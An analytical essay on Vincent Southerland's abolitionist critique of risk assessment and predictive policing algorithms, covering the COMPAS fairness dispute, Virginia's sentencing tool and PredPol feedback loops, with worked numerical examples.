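# Vincent Southerland's abolitionist critique of algorithms in policing and punishment

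## What Southerland argues and where the argument comes from

Vincent Southerland is a law professor at New York University (NYU) and a former public defender who writes about race, criminal law and technology. Since 2018 he has argued that the software American police and courts use to forecast crime cannot cure those institutions' racism. He thinks asking how to remove bias from a given tool is too narrow a question. His alternative draws on abolition, the project of ending reliance on police and prisons while building other means of safety, such as housing, health care and education. He does not expect abolition soon, and much of his writing is about what to do with the tools in the meantime. He calls police, courts, jails, prisons and supervision together the "criminal legal system" because the more common term, "criminal justice system", implies that the system delivers justice.

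Southerland first encountered these tools early in his career at the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office, where he often dealt with risk assessments. These score a person's chance of rearrest or of missing court, and judges consult them when deciding whether to release someone before trial. He cited the score when it favoured his client and raised problems with the calculation when it didn't. He told NYU Law in 2022 that he gave little thought at the time to the scores' broader role. According to Just Security's biography, he also spent seven years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, and became a federal public defender in New York in 2015. In February 2017 he moved to NYU as the first executive director of its Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. He now teaches a clinic there on criminal defence and reentry, the return of prisoners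 to ordinary life.

In *Public Defense and an Abolitionist Ethic* (2024), Southerland recalls that defence work made him feel like "a well-intentioned chaperone to clients traversing a gauntlet". He wondered whether defenders did anything more than help a terrible system run efficiently and look legitimate, and he has much the same worry about software.

In *The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System* (2021), Southerland uses "algorithmic tools" to cover machine learning, automated decision-making and actuarial scoring, since all of them use past data to forecast an event or a person's behaviour. Police use such tools to forecast where crime will happen and who will commit it or be a victim of it. Courts use them to set bail and choose sentences. Prisons use them to classify inmates, and officials use them for parole, probation and reentry. Decisions at one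 stage can affect forecasts at another. For example, an arrest that follows from a patrol forecast can later count as a pending charge in the arrested person's bail score.

### Abolition and the permanence of racism

*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarises the position of police and prison abolitionists. They hold that policing and prison do more harm than people ordinarily assume, especially to marginalised racial groups, that reforms alone cannot put this right, and that only substantially eliminating both would therefore make a serious difference. The second claim is the contentious one, since many reformers accept the first and conclude that the system needs repair.

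Abolitionists reply that the system isn't broken. In *Foreword: Abolition Constitutionalism* (2019), Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, traces police, prisons and the death penalty to slavery and the white supremacist order that followed it. She opens with Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom one Mississippi prosecutor tried six times for the same four murders, striking 41 of 42 prospective Black jurors across the trials. The Supreme Court overturned Flowers's conviction in 2019 because of this discrimination, but he stayed in custody, and when Roberts wrote, the state could still try him a seventh time. Roberts reads the case as evidence that criminal procedure still maintains a racial order the Constitution supposedly ended. One case can't establish that about a whole system, and she rests the claim on the longer history.

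Southerland starts from this history in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance Technologies*, a 2022 draft of the article that the *UCLA Law Review* published in 2023. He also takes three ideas from other abolitionists that explain why an abolitionist might pursue regulation.

Southerland takes from the legal scholar Allegra McLeod the idea that abolition is gradual, proceeding through steady decarceration and through partial alternatives that compete with the existing system and contradict some of its premises before they can replace it. Amna Akbar, another legal scholar, supplies the phrase "abolitionist horizon". A reform with that horizon shrinks the role of the police and funds social provision instead. For the interim, the organiser Mariame Kaba supports "non-reformist reforms", partial changes that do not make the system harder to dismantle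 later. Closing a wing of a jail would qualify, but building a more comfortable jail probably would not, since the new building would need prisoners and a budget for decades. Southerland admits that the line is not always clear, and with technology it is often very unclear, because a rule that limits what police may do with a camera also permits them to have one.

His other main source is critical race theory, a school of legal scholarship that looks for racism in ordinary rules and institutions as well as in individual prejudice. According to Hammer & Hope's biography of Southerland, he has co-edited a volume of lectures named for Derrick Bell, one of the school's founders. In the 2021 article he calls racism "a feature, not a bug of American life" and adopts Bell's premise that racial equality is "not a realistic goal". In Bell's view, victories are temporary because racial patterns adapt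 in ways that preserve white dominance.

If racism is permanent, nobody can wait for clean data or an unbiased police department before deciding what to do about software. Designers and overseers instead have to assume that racism will shape both a tool's inputs and its uses. Southerland calls this way of designing and judging tools a racial justice lens.

The premise is also in tension with abolition. If racism runs through all the institutions that govern Americans, it presumably runs through the schools, clinics and housing agencies that abolitionists want to fund. Southerland could answer that a racist school system does less damage than a racist prison system, and that temporary gains are worth having. That seems reasonable, but it makes harm reduction the goal of abolition and gives up any promise of an institution free of racism.

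### The argument in five steps

Put in order, his case against treating bias as a technical fault runs like this:

1. **The criminal legal system works as a means of racial control.** This step is mainly historical. In the draft, Southerland cites slave patrols, New York's "lantern laws" of the early 1700s, which made Black people carry a light after dark, and the bugging of Martin Luther King Jr.'s phone.
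2. **Algorithmic tools learn from that system's records.** This is empirical. In Ferguson, Missouri, to take a figure from his 2018 essay for the ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, Black people were 67 percent of the population and 93 percent of those whom police arrested.
3. **Officials point the tools at the accused, so reform comes to mean changing the accused.** This is partly a description of what the tools forecast and partly an interpretation of what follows. The police, prosecutors and judges carry on as before. Southerland calls the result "retail reforms where wholesale change is needed".
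4. **The tools add to the system's power.** This is empirical too, and partly a prediction. With them, fewer officers can watch more people and places. Vendors also market the tools as race-neutral, which lends the decisions an air of objectivity.
5. **So anyone who wants to use a tool must first justify using it at all, and its accuracy comes second.** This is a moral claim about who bears the burden of proof.

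The argument depends mostly on the first and fourth steps. Someone who accepts only the second will want better data and perhaps a fairness metric, a statistical test of whether a tool treats groups alike. This debiasing programme is a sensible response to bad records. But if the system works as racial control and software strengthens it, a more accurate tool could make matters worse by making that control more efficient.

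Southerland makes a stronger historical claim in the 2021 article than in the later draft. In the article he endorses critiques that describe the system as "designed from birth" to perpetuate racial caste. In the draft he says that the criminal law was not created to perpetuate slavery but came to serve it, and that American policing arose "at least in part" for that purpose. The later version is easier to defend and does not weaken his conclusion, which depends on how the system works today. Origins alone cannot settle that, so he needs current evidence about stops, arrests and sentences.

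The third step is weaker than it looks. A bail score forecasts what a defendant will do, but reformers who adopted such scores often wanted to change what judges do. They wanted to restrain judges' prejudices, end money bail and empty the jails. Southerland knows this, and in the 2021 article he describes the tools as the latest attempt to correct human judgment. The step still supports a narrower point: because only the defendant gets a score, the defendant's conduct needs explaining in court, rather than the judge's.

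There is also a serious argument against the fourth step, or at least against assuming that more police power is always bad for the people in question. The legal scholar Bennett Capers, whom Southerland discusses and partly credits in the draft, points out that neighbourhoods with the most crime also suffer from too little enforcement, with too many offences unsolved. Surveillance could help there. Southerland responds that people who already get more than their share of police attention do not need the police to have more power, and that arrests and convictions are a poor measure of safety. Accuracy studies will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what safety consists of.

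### From audits to abolition

Southerland did not start from this position. In April 2018 he published *With AI and Criminal Justice, the Devil Is in the Data* on the ACLU's website, and it reads as the work of a worried reformer. He still wrote "criminal justice system". He wanted risk assessments to account for the racism in their data, and he wanted the people who live under them to have a say. His main institutional proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment, which he took from the research institute AI Now. Under this scheme public agencies

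- list how and when they use algorithms to make decisions about people,
- give independent auditors meaningful access to the tools,
- build up their own expertise, and
- let the public assess and dispute how they use them.

He wrote that with such safeguards and a commitment to antiracist values, reformers could ensure the tools were "used for the public good". Parts of this argument already reflect his later views. For example, he asked officials to use the tools only within a system devoted to due process, fairness and decarceration, a condition that few American courts could claim to meet.

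In his 2018 ACLU essay, Southerland told reformers to make the eradication of racism the ultimate goal of any tool. In the 2021 Maryland article, he tells them to account for racism instead of trying to eradicate it. He makes four recommendations: acknowledge that racism is permanent; make officials and designers show that their tools do not perpetuate racial harm, whatever their intentions; use the tools to examine the system's own actors; and give people's accounts of their experience more weight than numbers. He still calls for impact assessments, as he did in 2018, but now as one requirement among several.

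Southerland calls the resulting attitude a "pragmatic abolitionist ethos". In the abstract, he explains that this means a very different criminal legal system, one that moves money from incarceration to community well-being, human welfare and rehabilitation, rather than the immediate absence of any system. He calls the immediate abolition of the tools, or of the system around them, "unlikely", and he hopes that people will use the tools, "problems and all", to help transform the system. So in 2021 he would still accept a tool if its users met strict conditions and its use served this larger shift.

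Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar, observes in *Racializing Algorithms* (2023) that scholars tend either to tinker around the tools or to call for their abolition, and she argues that both responses legitimate the way race structures society. Southerland falls between these two camps because he tinkers for abolitionist reasons. Whether her objection applies to him depends on whether the tinkering shifts any money or power. That is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one tool to the next.

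Southerland's language is stronger in the draft of the 2023 article, where he writes that technological tools, in the hands of police and against the groups they have traditionally over-policed, are "objects to be resisted and abolished, rather than embraced". This seems to reverse the position in his ACLU essay, partly because the subject has changed. The 2021 article covers forecasting tools across the whole system, including bail scores that sometimes helped him get a client released. The draft covers police surveillance with face recognition, licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and drones. Much of this equipment makes no forecasts, and a defence lawyer has little use for it in a bail hearing.

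He also qualifies the sentence in a footnote, writing that whether surveillance technology is desirable depends on who holds it and where they aim it. He says its harms are not inevitable, but considers harm "the most likely outcome" given the criticisms of the tools and the way the criminal system regularly works.

This is mostly consistent with his call for abolition. He wants to abolish the use of technology by police against particular people, and he can still welcome a camera that the public trains on the police. But a harm that is only likely is a better reason for a strong presumption against a tool than for a flat ban, and he later suggests that city councils adopt such a presumption.

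"Likely" is also a strong word for the evidence he cites. Three known wrongful arrests of Black men after false face recognition matches prove that the harm is real, but not how often a search goes wrong. More useful evidence comes from Baltimore, where 90 percent of recorded uses of one kind of cellphone tracker took place in mostly non-white areas. This shows who bears the burden of the technology, but not how many of those uses led to an unjust stop or arrest, or how many solved a crime that residents wanted solved.

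In the 2024 article on public defence, Southerland applies the same outlook to his old profession. He argues that defenders should keep fighting each client's case while also supporting movements that aim to shrink and eventually dismantle the system. He concedes that poor funding, scepticism about abolition and the difficulty of criminal defence stand in the way. The proposal also bears on technology. In the surveillance draft, he had already suggested that public defender offices oversee police equipment, since they know the people the police watch and their job is to oppose the state.

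## Risk scores in bail and sentencing, and what fairness metrics leave out

Most of the risk scores that American courts use are simple enough to calculate by hand. Developers use the records of past defendants to find facts that correlate with a later arrest or conviction, and they assign each fact a number of points. An official adds up a new defendant's points, and cut-offs turn the total into a label such as low, moderate or high risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Stevenson and Doleac call this a "weighted checklist".

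Risk assessment tools usually use age, gender and criminal history. Many also use employment or housing, and some use drug use, attitudes or family ties. Adding more inputs seems to improve accuracy only slightly. In research that Stevenson and Doleac cite, a rule based only on age and past missed court dates predicted future ones about as well as machine learning models with 64 inputs.

Virginia's tool for nonviolent felonies gave 13 points to anyone under 30 and only nine for five or more earlier terms in an adult jail or prison. The state had lengthened sentences for violent crime and was short of beds, so it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission set the cut-off for "low risk" to include the lowest-scoring 25 percent. By 2016, after several revisions, 46 percent of eligible offenders counted as low risk, according to *Judging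 Risk*, an article on how the state's judges used the tool. The label ranked defendants against each other and was never based on an agreed level of reoffending risk.

Most bail scores combine two distinct risks, rearrest and missing court, into one number, as NYU Law notes in its summary of Southerland's 2021 article. Someone who loses track of court dates may need only a text reminder, but a judge who sees a single high score can't tell that person from someone likely to commit a robbery.

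### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, gives defendants separate scores from 1 to 10 for recidivism, violence and failure to appear. It draws on 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, but none about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica set off the modern argument about fairness metrics with *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the tool. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly for pretrial release, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years.

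ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts any score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

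Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS and called ProPublica's statistics faulty. Northpointe objected to the cut-off too, but ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only "high" scores widened the gap in false alarms to three to one.

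Both sides calculated correctly, as a hypothetical example shows. A court scores 1,000 defendants from a town's Eastside and 1,000 from its Westside, and the police later rearrest 500 of the Eastsiders and 250 of the Westsiders. In each group, the tool flags 70 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 70 percent of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
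| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrests | 500 | 250 |
| Flags | 500 | 250 |
| Flags followed by a rearrest | 350 | 175 |
| Flags with no rearrest | 150 | 75 |
| All defendants with no rearrest | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

On Northpointe's test the tool is fair, because a flag signals a 70 percent chance of rearrest on either side of town. On ProPublica's test it isn't, because an Eastsider with no rearrest was three times as likely as a Westsider to have a flag. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this has to happen, using an equation that holds for any tool of this kind:

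FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group who are rearrested. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. PPV and FNR are the same on both sides of the town, so only p/(1 − p) differs. It equals 1 on the Eastside and one third on the Westside, so the Eastside's false positive rate is three times the Westside's.

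When groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal rearrest rates, exceedingly rare. In Broward County, the rearrest rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. A designer could use separate cut-offs to equalise false positive rates, but then flags would be less reliable for one group, or the tool would miss more of one group's rearrests.

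Chouldechova also converts error rates into jail time. If every flag in the town added 60 days in jail, people who are not rearrested would serve an average of 18 extra days on the Eastside and six on the Westside. She adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

All these figures measure arrests. Suppose that 500 people on each side of town actually reoffended, and that the police caught every Eastside offender but only half of those on the Westside. The table would stay the same. Yet the tool flagged only 250 Westsiders, half as many as on the Eastside, although equal numbers reoffended. It therefore flagged at most half of the Westside's reoffenders, compared with 70 percent of the Eastside's. Among people who committed no new crime, it flagged at most 15 percent of Westsiders, compared with 30 percent of Eastsiders.

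This undermines both ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's, since both count a person the police didn't catch as a person who did nothing. Nobody knows how large the error is in a real county, because undetected crimes leave no record, but it presumably varies by offence. Arrest data can also overstate crime. Southerland points out that they don't show how a case ended, so an arrest that led to a dismissal still makes a community look more dangerous.

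### Objections that better data would not answer

Some of Southerland's objections would apply even if records of who committed which crimes were perfectly accurate. He calls actuarial scores "a form of digital profiling" because they base a person's treatment on their resemblance to a group. Virginia's risk score, for example, adds 13 points for youth. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame, but a forecast of reoffending makes it a reason for prison.

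Judges without a risk score also generalise, and nobody can inspect how they weigh the evidence. The legal scholar Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the problem is prediction itself, because any forecast carries past inequality forward. A court that drops the algorithm but goes on predicting therefore keeps the problem. This seems right, and it means that the profiling objection counts against jailing people on any forecast, whether a judge or an algorithm makes it.

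Southerland also writes that the law for rooting out racial bias "insulates these tools from review". Under the Equal Protection Clause, a defendant who challenges a racially neutral rule generally has to prove that an official meant to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that statistics on racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences were not enough without proof of intent in the prisoner's own case. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the decision as a barrier to racial justice claims in criminal cases. Risk scores make these claims even harder to win, because if a vendor left race out of the formula and a judge merely read the result, it is hard to see whose intent the defendant could prove.

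Equal protection law may also obstruct attempts to fix these tools. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose including race when estimating the model's weights, so that a job or a criminal record no longer acts as a proxy for race, and then scoring all defendants as though they were of the same race. Their results from New York City arraignments between 2008 and 2013, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, indicate that tools without race as an input still produce racial disparities. They argue that equal protection law allows their correction, but the usual legal view is against any explicit use of race.

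If the Eastside were mostly Black and the Westside mostly white, the correction would remove much of the average gap that the other inputs don't explain. That would be right only if policing, rather than conduct, caused the gap, and we can't tell which did from arrest records alone.

Southerland's demand that officials justify using a tool before they discuss its accuracy points to another gap. No fairness metric can determine whether a score should lead to detention. On both sides of the town, 30 percent of flagged people are not rearrested, and the metrics don't show whether that error rate is acceptable when the result is jail. They also don't show what the arrests are for. ProPublica's count of new offences included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence.

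One of ProPublica's cases shows how a risk score can lengthen a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail as part of a plea deal. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without COMPAS. A tool that performed perfectly on every metric could have added the same six months to Zilly's sentence.

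### What the Virginia tool did

Southerland cites the Virginia study as evidence that risk scores have not achieved what reformers wanted. Virginia introduced the tool statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent record and whose recommended sentence was jail or prison. If a person scored below the cut-off, a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

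Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So judges took the scores into account, although they followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion.

They then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change, and the benefit disappeared. The incarceration rate and average sentence of eligible defendants did not change. Judges had apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly, which cancelled out the leniency towards low scorers. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the main estimate, the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point.

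Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent. The gap between Black and white defendants did not detectably change statewide, but it grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

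Supporters of the tool had more favorable figures. ProPublica reported that, according to the sentencing commission, judges diverted nearly half of the defendants in 2014. It also reported that growth in the state's prison population had slowed to 5 percent since 2005, from 31 percent in the previous decade. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so Stevenson and Doleac's result is more reliable.

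A footnote in Stevenson and Doleac's paper is perhaps the best evidence for Southerland's view of debiasing. The revised Virginia tool dropped socioeconomic markers, which critics had long wanted removed. Two of these, employment and marital status, had been among the four largest contributors to the racial gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or recidivism.

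Better modelling would not have made the tool much more accurate. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), the Virginia risk score ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Their own machine learning model, which used many more inputs, including race, did so 59.1 percent of the time.

Other parts of the study fit his case less well. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that in simulations where judges follow the tool strictly, incarceration falls and sentences for the young rise. The result depends heavily on what happens to each class of defendant. Across the variants in the appendix, the chance of incarceration falls by as much as 19 percentage points, but in one it rises by about 5. Still, a reformer could reasonably conclude that judges should have had less discretion,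 which is close to the opposite of what Southerland recommends.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders complicates Southerland's critique further. Legislators wanted longer sentences for high scorers, and the score could only raise the recommended maximum. After the state adopted the tool, incarceration for rape convictions fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gives them cover if someone they treat leniently reoffends. This should interest abolitionists who are pragmatic about tools, because the software reduced punishment, even if unintentionally.

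The data come from sentencing in the early 2000s, so they are less informative about bail. For bail, a simulation that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 percent without adding to the jail population. But the few studies of actual adoption available in 2019 found wider racial disparities, largely because some regions used the scores more than others. The tools have spread, and the 2023 appendix lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it.

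### Who has to prove harm

Southerland would put the burden of proof on a tool's designers and users. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a relative increase of 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences. On that evidence, the tool could stay in use if challengers had to prove harm, but not if the state had to prove there was none.

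"No racial harm" still needs a definition. When arrest rates differ, a tool that passes one metric will fail another, so requiring it to pass them all would amount to a ban. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) proposes judging a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority, including its long-term effect on racial stratification. For a Black Eastside, that means weighing the time in jail and the damage to families against any crime the detentions prevented in the neighbourhood. This suits Southerland's purpose better than any error rate because it counts consequences and doesn't depend on intent, but it is much harder to calculate. Even in Virginia, which keeps a database of every felony sentence, the effect on sentences remained uncertain, although that is the easy part to measure.

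The test also needs to compare software with judges who decide without it. In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences roughly 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Applying the burden of proof to software but not to unaided judges would protect a status quo that also causes racial harm.

Southerland prefers personal narrative to numbers, a preference he ties to a system of "individualized justice". Zilly's case shows the appeal. He said the score took no account of his religious conversion, his struggle to quit drugs or his efforts to be available for his son. But whether a narrative helps depends on the judge's sympathy. Virginia's judges used their discretion to spare many young defendants whose scores would have meant prison, but they also used it to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Narrative would probably help most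 where it can only reduce a sentence. Southerland could accept that limit without giving up much.

Green's proposal avoids some of this by changing what a score leads to. He calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it examines a single decision in isolation, and argues for a "substantive" kind that reduces both the inequalities feeding into the decision and the harm that follows from an unfavourable one. The mathematics does not change, but mistakes do less harm. If people flagged in the town got a lift to court or a place in drug treatment, the Eastside's 30 percent false positive rate would mean some wasted appointments. Mayson also favours a supportive response to risk, and Southerland largely agrees with them both on this point. The obstacle is money, since a jail bed is often available when a treatment place is not.

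In *Racializing Algorithms*, Jessica Eaglin distinguishes concern about racial disparities from questioning race itself, which society produces and the law helps maintain. Her objection applies to any fairness metric, because such metrics treat "Black" and "white" as settled facts about defendants and compare the totals for each group. Adjusting or abolishing the tool does not change how society produces race. In a later essay, *Opening the Black Box*, she warns against focusing on particular technologies at the expense of the legal and social structures that sustain racial inequality.

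She is right that a court could stop using risk scores and still sort people much as before. But meeting Southerland's burden of proof requires the categories she wants to question, because without a record of defendants' race, nobody could show that a tool had harmed Black defendants.

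## Predictive policing and the argument for better algorithms

Bail scores apply to people the police have already arrested, but police use predictive software earlier, to decide whom to watch or where to patrol. Chicago's police used one version to draw up a "heat list" of about 400 people they thought might be involved in violence. In late 2013, a commander made an unannounced visit to one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tell his story in *To predict and serve?* (2016), though their article is mainly about software that forecasts where crime will happen.

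PredPol was then one of the largest American vendors of such software. Its algorithm derives from earthquake models and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each day it uses recent crime records to estimate a crime rate for every square on a grid of the city, then flags the squares with the highest rates as hotspots. Officers give those squares extra attention the next day, and whatever they record goes into later forecasts. The company says that excluding race data "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations seen with other predictive models, according to The Markup (2021).

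### The Oakland test

Lum and Isaac, working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), tested what this procedure does with skewed records. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they used a national health survey that asks a representative sample of Americans about their drug use. They applied its 2011 results to a simulated population with the demographic make-up of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Then they ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug crime records and counted how often it would have flagged each square during 2011.

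They estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The algorithm flagged the places where police had already made most of their arrests. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

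Nobody patrolled Oakland using these forecasts, and PredPol did not predict drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that any reasonable model would have produced much the same map from the same records. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. HRDAG answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. Dealing could still account for the other third or so, and it could well be concentrated on a few streets. Part of the gap between the arrest map and the survey may therefore reflect real differences in where drug crime occurs, though dealing seems unlikely to explain a factor of 200.

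Drug crime is close to a worst case for distorted police records, though. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so the record depends heavily on where officers look. A burglary victim has more reason to report the crime. Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast property crime, so the Oakland test doesn't show how distorted those forecasts were.

Southerland (2018) supports the same point with figures from three police departments. In Ferguson, where about two in three residents were Black, Black people accounted for 85 percent of vehicle stops, 90 percent of citations and 95 percent of jaywalking charges. Newark, New Jersey, was 54 percent Black, but Black people made up 79 percent of people arrested and 85 percent of pedestrians stopped. In New York City, 83 percent of stops were of Black and Latino residents, and 88 percent of stops led to no further action.

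Population shares alone don't prove bias, because groups may offend at different rates. The jaywalking figure is the strongest evidence of bias, since many people jaywalk and it goes on record only when an officer pays attention to it. New York's figure is less directly relevant to a system like PredPol, because a stop that uncovers no crime doesn't normally add one to the map.

### How a small error grows

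Skewed crime records do more damage when they determine where police patrol, because the patrols produce the next set of records. Suppose a city has two districts, each with 100 offences a month. Past records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in the first. The software uses those records to send 80 of the city's 100 patrols to the first district. If each patrol records one offence, the new records show 80 offences in the first district and 20 in the second.

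| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offences this month | 100 | 100 |
| Past records | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols | 80 | 20 |
| New records | 80 | 20 |
| Running total | 140 | 60 |
| Share of all records | 70% | 30% |

The first district's share has risen from 60 to 70 percent with no difference in crime. If the city keeps the same patrol pattern, the share will climb towards 80 percent.

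Much of this happens because the software gives 80 percent of the patrols to a district with 60 percent of the records. If the city had split its patrols 60 to 40, the totals would be 120 and 80, and the district's share would stay at 60 percent. The old error would remain but wouldn't grow. A system that flags only the top-ranked squares also tends to assign patrols out of proportion to the records.

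The example also assumes that only patrols create records. If residents of each district reported another 20 offences, the first district's share would reach 67 percent instead of 70. The example further assumes that the eightieth patrol records as many offences as the first and that no patrol deters anyone, but real patrols get in each other's way and scare off some offenders. If those effects halved what each patrol recorded in the first district, its share would rise only to 62.5 percent. If the 80 patrols recorded fewer than 30 offences in total, the share would fall.

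Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop on the Oakland data by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it had already targeted. They chose the 20 percent figure themselves, so the simulation shows how the loop can work but doesn't measure how strong it is in a real police department.

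### Can better data fix it?

One answer from reformers is to correct the records before the software uses them, which NYU Law lists among Southerland's own proposals. In the example, an analyst would multiply the second district's past records by 1.5. But the analyst would have to know that the two districts' true numbers were equal, and most crimes have no local survey to show this. Lum and Isaac could make their comparison only because a health survey measures drug use.

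A more practical correction is to count offences per patrol instead of total offences. In the example, both districts yield one record per patrol, so the software would have no basis for favouring the first. *Abolition by Algorithm* relies on something like this in a footnote, which calls the feedback argument puzzling because an extra patrol should find less in an over-policed neighbourhood than in an under-policed one, so algorithms ought to even out policing. That is right for software that has data on where the patrols went, but PredPol's three inputs did not include it.

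Another answer is to use only data on crimes that victims report. This breaks the feedback loop, because patrols no longer generate the data. But trust in the police varies between neighbourhoods, and people who distrust the police may not call them even after a robbery, so a map of victim reports could leave out a neighbourhood that badly needs help.

Southerland supports audits, which would at least show whom the extra patrols affect. The Markup notes that independent reviews have been rare because vendors have not released their raw data. Even with full access to that data, an auditor who checked the forecasts against later police records would be comparing two sets of information that both depend on where police decided to patrol.

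All of these repairs help, and for burglary they might produce a fairly good map. Southerland's deeper objection would still apply, because even a good map would lead to more police.

### Capers's case for more surveillance

Bennett Capers thinks more policing could be what Black neighbourhoods need, provided it is fairer. In *Race, Technology, and the Future of Policing* (2016), he starts with the failures of human suspicion. New York police found about one firearm for every 1,000 stops between 2004 and 2012. New Jersey troopers found evidence of crime in 13 percent of searches of Black motorists and 25 percent of searches of white motorists, which suggests that they searched Black motorists on weaker grounds.

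Capers would give police cameras in virtually all public spaces, face recognition that searches driver's licence and social media photos, large commercial databases, and scanners that detect a concealed gun from a distance. A scanner could show an officer that the bulge in a Black teenager's jacket is a phone and that a white tourist has a gun. Officers would make far fewer stops and could spend the time on serious crime. He points out that about a third of American murders end without an arrest. The cameras would also record the police.

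In *Race, Policing, and Technology* (2017), Capers proposes less "hard surveillance of people of color" in return for more "soft surveillance" of everyone, which would reduce everyone's privacy. The proposal depends on the surveillance actually covering everyone. Capers himself says that the cameras are concentrated in poor, Black and brown communities and around likely terrorist targets. A city that bought the equipment but never extended it to its wealthy districts would intensify this existing pattern.

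Southerland finds Capers convincing on under-enforcement, but argues in the draft of his surveillance article that technology in police hands is a "force multiplier", whatever the motive for buying it. The technology also moves decisions to an earlier and less visible stage. A person can contest a street stop in court, but may never learn that an officer ran a facial recognition search. Southerland quotes Lawrence Grandpre, of the Baltimore group Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, who rejects the choice between violent crime and mass incarceration and defines safety as "the creation of conditions for human flourishing".

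But a multiplier also multiplies whatever good the police do. One study that *Abolition by Algorithm* cites found that every 10 to 17 officers hired prevented about one homicide a year, and that the benefit per person was larger for Black people. Southerland therefore also needs to argue that spending the same money on housing or health care would protect these residents at least as well. Capers needs to explain why a department with better scanners would use the time it saved to solve murders rather than to look for more minor offences.

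### Other uses for a forecast

Southerland suggests keeping some forecasts but treating hot spots as a public health matter, with support and investment sent there instead of more police. Errors would then do less harm. If the city in the example sent youth workers and repaired street lights in the first district, the skewed records would give that district more than its share of help, which is unfair to the second district but does no one much harm. It would also break the loop, because this help wouldn't generate new crime reports as extra policing does.

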